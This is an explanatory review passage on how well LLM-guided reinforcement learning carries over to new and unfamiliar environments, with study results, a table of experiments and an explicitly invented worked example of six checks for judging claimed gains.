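LLM-written reward code worked better when the prompt included background knowledge of the environment's functions. On the robot tasks, students trained on GPT-4o's code succeeded 76% of the time with that knowledge and 5% without it. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 10% and 0%. Students trained using pairwise comparisons by PaliGemma, a much smaller model that takes images as input, succeeded 72% of the time without that knowledge. So a method's success in simulators with well-documented code is weak evidence that it will work from camera images alone.

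An LLM's comparisons may carry over to other environments better than its predictions or actions, because judging progress takes less knowledge. When Klissarov and colleagues asked an LLM to predict the next observation, it was right 65% of the time on the web tasks, 28% in Wordle and never in NetHack. Yet an LLM's comparisons produced a useful reward for NetHack.

The prompts contained some human knowledge of each domain. The NetHack prompt suggested killing monsters, collecting gold and going down stairs, and the Wordle prompt explained the colours. The study shows that the method carries over when somebody can write a few such sentences.

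The size of the gain can also vary widely within one family of tasks. Nourzad and Joe-Wong ran their method on six small tasks. On FrozenLake, plain PPO eventually reached the same return as their method. On RedBall, where the agent must find a red ball, PPO stayed well below the best return, but a learner with ready-made options caught up. On two tasks with doors, their method succeeded about twice as often as the learner with options. Similarly, Shihab and colleagues' controller showed a gain on one BabyAI task but not on the other.

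LLM guidance seems to help most where exploration without it almost never succeeds, so a simple first test in a new environment is to train the unguided baseline for a while. If the baseline already collects rewards regularly, guidance can probably do no more than speed up learning.

### Environments the LLM does not know well

The perplexity of the text that describes an environment is one sign of how unfamiliar the environment is to a language model. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a text. A value of 6 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, measured perplexity for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It was 6 for ALFWorld's descriptions and 12 for those of WebShop, a simulated online shop. It was 164 for the symbols that represent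 a board in Sokoban, a box-pushing game, and 187 for those in FrozenLake.

The team then trained this model by reinforcement learning. In ALFWorld and WebShop, it became more likely to succeed both on a single attempt and at least once in eight attempts. In Sokoban and FrozenLake, its single-attempt success rate rose a little, but its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts fell because it had settled on a few solutions and stopped trying others. In Sudoku, its already low success rate fell to zero.

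One remedy was to add a plainer description of the state, such as the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals. Another was to train the model to describe the current state and predict the next one before it learned from reward. A program replaced the model's descriptions and predictions with the true states, and the model trained on the corrected text. In the table, the first number is the success rate of a single attempt, and the second is the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

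| Model and training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model before training | 16% / 47% | 17% / 49% | 2% / 11% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 26% / 34% | 22% / 31% | 0% / 0% |
| With plainer descriptions | 53% / 54% | 28% / 35% | 39% / 72% |
| With plainer descriptions and prediction practice | 60% / 70% | 71% / 75% | 60% / 95% |
| Untrained 20B model with plainer descriptions | 55% / 89% | 73% / 100% | 68% / 100% |

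Chen and colleagues write that their small models can surpass the 20-billion-parameter one. The 1.5B model does so only on single attempts in Sokoban when both it and the larger model are given the same descriptions.

These students had no larger teacher, so the study doesn't measure the value of an LLM's advice. It does show that notation may make an environment unfamiliar, since the plainer description alone doubled the success rate in Sokoban. Familiarity also depends on the model. In Nourzad and Joe-Wong's experiments, three queries to GPT-o4-mini about a FrozenLake map were enough to speed up early learning. Perplexity is only a rough warning sign, because Sudoku's score of 15.5 was close to WebShop's, but training went well in only one of them.

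### Predicting how people will behave

In a health app, an agent doesn't know in advance how people will behave. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (Albers, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) used data from four earlier studies in which a program chose, for example, how to persuade people to prepare for quitting smoking. The researchers described a user's state and the program's action to an LLM, which predicted how much effort the user would make and what state they would be in next. A reinforcement-learning algorithm computed a policy from 500 of these predictions per action, and the researchers tested it in a simulation built from the real users' data.

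The tests used five open-weight LLMs and ten wordings of each prompt. All the resulting policies beat the weakest baselines, which were the worst possible policy or random choice. Only one policy, from Llama 3.3 70B in a study with just two actions, matched the best policy. In the study on mental well-being, only that model's policy beat one that ignored predictions about users.

Estimates of rewards and state changes based on 40 to 200 real records per action (only 80 to 400 in total for the study with two actions) were more accurate than those of any LLM or of human raters, who did about as well as the best LLMs. Adding more than about 200 imagined records per action hardly helped, as one would expect if the LLM repeats the same errors.

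The comparison somewhat favours real data, because the team drew the small real samples from the same records that defined the correct answer. The persuasion study had about 473 records per action, so a sample of 200 contained up to 42% of them. A sample from new users would probably be less accurate. Accurate estimates also aren't always necessary, since a policy only needs to rank the actions correctly. This may be why Llama's policy for two actions was nearly optimal even though its estimates were worse than those from real data.

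No LLM or prompt style was best in every case. Longer prompts tended to help in one study and hurt slightly in two others, and asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. There is therefore no way to tell which prompt to use without real data. With a few hundred records, it may be better to learn from them directly, or to check the LLM's predictions against them before relying on the predictions.

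### Familiar benchmarks and altered rules

Many environments in this field are public, as are their code, published solutions and reward functions. An LLM may therefore raise the score through general knowledge that is useful in any environment, such as that keys open doors, or through a memorized solution that works only on that benchmark. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill redrew a maze and built NoiseWorld to guard against memorized solutions.

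A common test is to hide the familiar names. *EnvGen* (2024), which uses GPT-4 Turbo to design practice environments for a small agent, replaced the names of the environment's settings with obscure ones, and the agent's score fell from 32.2 to 28.5. The LLM had evidently used information in the names, but its designs still helped somewhat without it.

However, a capable LLM may recognise a familiar environment even after it is renamed. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised noughts and crosses by changing the markers to B and W and leaving out the game's name. The models played about as well as before and often named the game in their reasoning. An unchanged score after renaming therefore doesn't show that the model isn't using prior knowledge.

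Klissarov and colleagues ran a harder test by changing the meaning of the colours in Wordle. The LLM's judgements had matched the value of each position almost perfectly in the normal game, but they matched it very poorly after the change. Adding hints about the new rules to the prompt restored the match, although this works only if somebody knows that the rules have changed. The researchers did not report training a student on these judgements, but a student trained on the ones made without hints would have learned from a misleading reward.

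*SciGame* (2026) reports a similar effect in games where LLMs have to discover a scientific law. In tasks based on historical discoveries, nine LLMs averaged a 58.6% success rate with the real laws after four preset observations. With altered laws, even the best model succeeded in only 1.7% of tasks, although it could choose its own experiments. In another set of tasks, the average with the real laws was lower, at 21.3%, but the best model's success rate with altered laws was higher, at 16.7%. The altered laws were harder to discover in the set where the models knew the real laws better, which suggests that this knowledge hindered them.

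*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) uses games whose hidden rules exist in no other game and sometimes contradict common sense. The visible situation changes between episodes while the core rule stays the same, so an agent can't succeed by memorising one solution.

Researchers can also measure how much a system learns beyond what the LLM supplies at the start. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), an LLM writes a program that predicts how a grid world behaves. In a lava room, the agent won 8% of episodes using the program from a single query, and 83% after the system refined it with recorded data. On a task called Block, the same process raised the rate only from 49% to 60%. Learning from data therefore accounted for most of the success in the lava room but only a small part of it on Block.

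### What the main studies tested

The table sorts some of the main studies by the kind of generalisation they tested. "New environments" here means the researchers trained a separate student or wrote a separate program for each task.

| Study | Environment | Teacher | Repetitions | Kind tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | MiniGrid, simulated house | ChatGLM-turbo, Vicuna 7B | 1,000 test episodes per grid task, 100 for the robot | New layouts, new environments |
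| Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues | MiniGrid | Llama 3 70B and two others | 3 or 5 training runs | New environments |
| Lee and colleagues | MiniGrid | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 3 training runs | New environments |
| Kadkol and Wong | MiniGrid | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 training runs | New environments |
| Nourzad and Joe-Wong | FrozenLake, MiniGrid, BabyAI | GPT-o4-mini | 4 training runs | New layouts, new environments |
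| Shihab and colleagues | BabyAI | Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B | 20 training runs | New environments |
| Eureka | 29 simulated robot tasks | GPT-4 | 5 students per final reward | New environments |
| Tholl and colleagues, 2026 | CybORG | Security-trained Llama 8B | 10 training runs | New environments |
| Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill | 19 environments, including NoiseWorld | Gemini 3 Pro | 10 programs per round | New environments, unfamiliar environments |
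| Klissarov and colleagues, 2024 | Web tasks, Wordle, NetHack, robot arm | Llama 3, PaliGemma | 10 training runs | New environments, unfamiliar environments |
| Albers and colleagues | Four health studies | Five open-weight LLMs | 10 wordings per prompt | New environments, unfamiliar environments |

Six of the eleven studies rely mainly on MiniGrid or BabyAI, so much of the evidence about new environments comes from small rooms with keys, doors and coloured objects. Testing one student on a thousand episodes measures its performance precisely, but it takes several training runs to tell whether the method would produce an equally good student again.

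### How to judge a claimed gain

Suppose a paper reports that a student guided by an LLM reaches 90% success in a key-and-door room after 200,000 steps, while PPO needs a million, and claims in its abstract that the student is "five times faster". This paper and its numbers are invented, but the six checks apply to real papers.

**1. A fair baseline has the same options and information as the LLM-guided learner.** The invented teacher had five ready-made options. A learner with the same options and no LLM needs 400,000 steps, so the LLM makes learning twice as fast, not five times. Methods that use the same LLM can still differ in the information they get. *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used Qwen3 8B for every LLM-guided method it compared in Crafter, but its own method also drew on knowledge from DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion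 parameters.

The guided student took 120,000, 200,000 and 280,000 steps in its three training runs, and the learner with options took 300,000, 400,000 and 500,000. The average saving is 200,000 steps, but the 95% interval runs from about −10,000 to 410,000, so three runs of each are too few to rule out that there is no gain. Ten runs of each, with the same average and spread, would narrow the interval to roughly 115,000 to 285,000. If the LLM writes reward code, the researchers also have to get it to write the code several times, because the code can vary far more than the training does.

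**3. How much tuning went into the prompt?** In the invented example, the researchers revised their prompt six times and trained a student for 200,000 steps after each revision. These discarded runs add 1.2 million steps. Each later student saves 200,000, so the method saves steps overall only from the seventh student onward. Any tuning of the baseline should count in the same way. The prompt may also contain human help. In Kadkol and Wong's study, for example, the prompt could include a written strategy for solving the task.

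**4. The comparison should include the LLM's queries.** The teacher answered 30,000 queries at three seconds each, which took 25 hours. A simulator that runs 1,000 steps a second needs only 200 seconds for the 200,000 steps saved, so the guidance takes longer than the training it replaces. A robot that takes one step a second would need 56 hours for those steps, so the guidance would save time. The choice of measure can also change which method looks better. Nourzad and Joe-Wong's method used about 30 queries per run, while LLM4Teach used more than 500, learned faster at first and ended at a similar level. Their method was better per query, but LLM4Teach may suit someone who can easily make more queries.

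**5. The teacher may be out of date.** The invented paper used an LLM from 2024. A current model may give better advice, or it may solve the task so well that the student's only advantages are speed and cost. Its training data is also more likely to include material about the benchmark, so a better result isn't necessarily due to better reasoning. Researchers should repeat the main comparison with a current model and test that model alone. The choice of teacher can matter a great deal. When Nourzad and Joe-Wong tried several LLMs, Gemma 3 did poorly because it recommended checking the door after every pickup.

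**6. The test environments should have played no part in development.** The invented method runs on five new tasks with its prompt and settings fixed. It is 2.4, 1.6, 1.1, 1.0 and 0.7 times as fast as the learner with the same options. The median is 1.1, but reporting only the first two tasks would give an average of 2.

Two further runs in the original room test the role of prior knowledge. In the first, the teacher's text uses nonsense words for "key" and "door". The student's task is unchanged because it sees only coded tiles. The learner with options still needs 400,000 steps and the guided student needs 350,000, so three quarters of the original saving depended on the names. In the second run, the door opens only with a key of a different colour. The guided student needs 520,000 steps and the learner with options 400,000, so the LLM's advice slows learning. Adding one sentence about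 the new rule to the prompt reduces the guided student's requirement to 210,000 steps.

The invented paper could fairly claim that its method probably halves the training steps in the room it was tuned for but makes little difference on most other tasks. It could also say that readers can expect a gain when the LLM has learned the rules or somebody can write them down.
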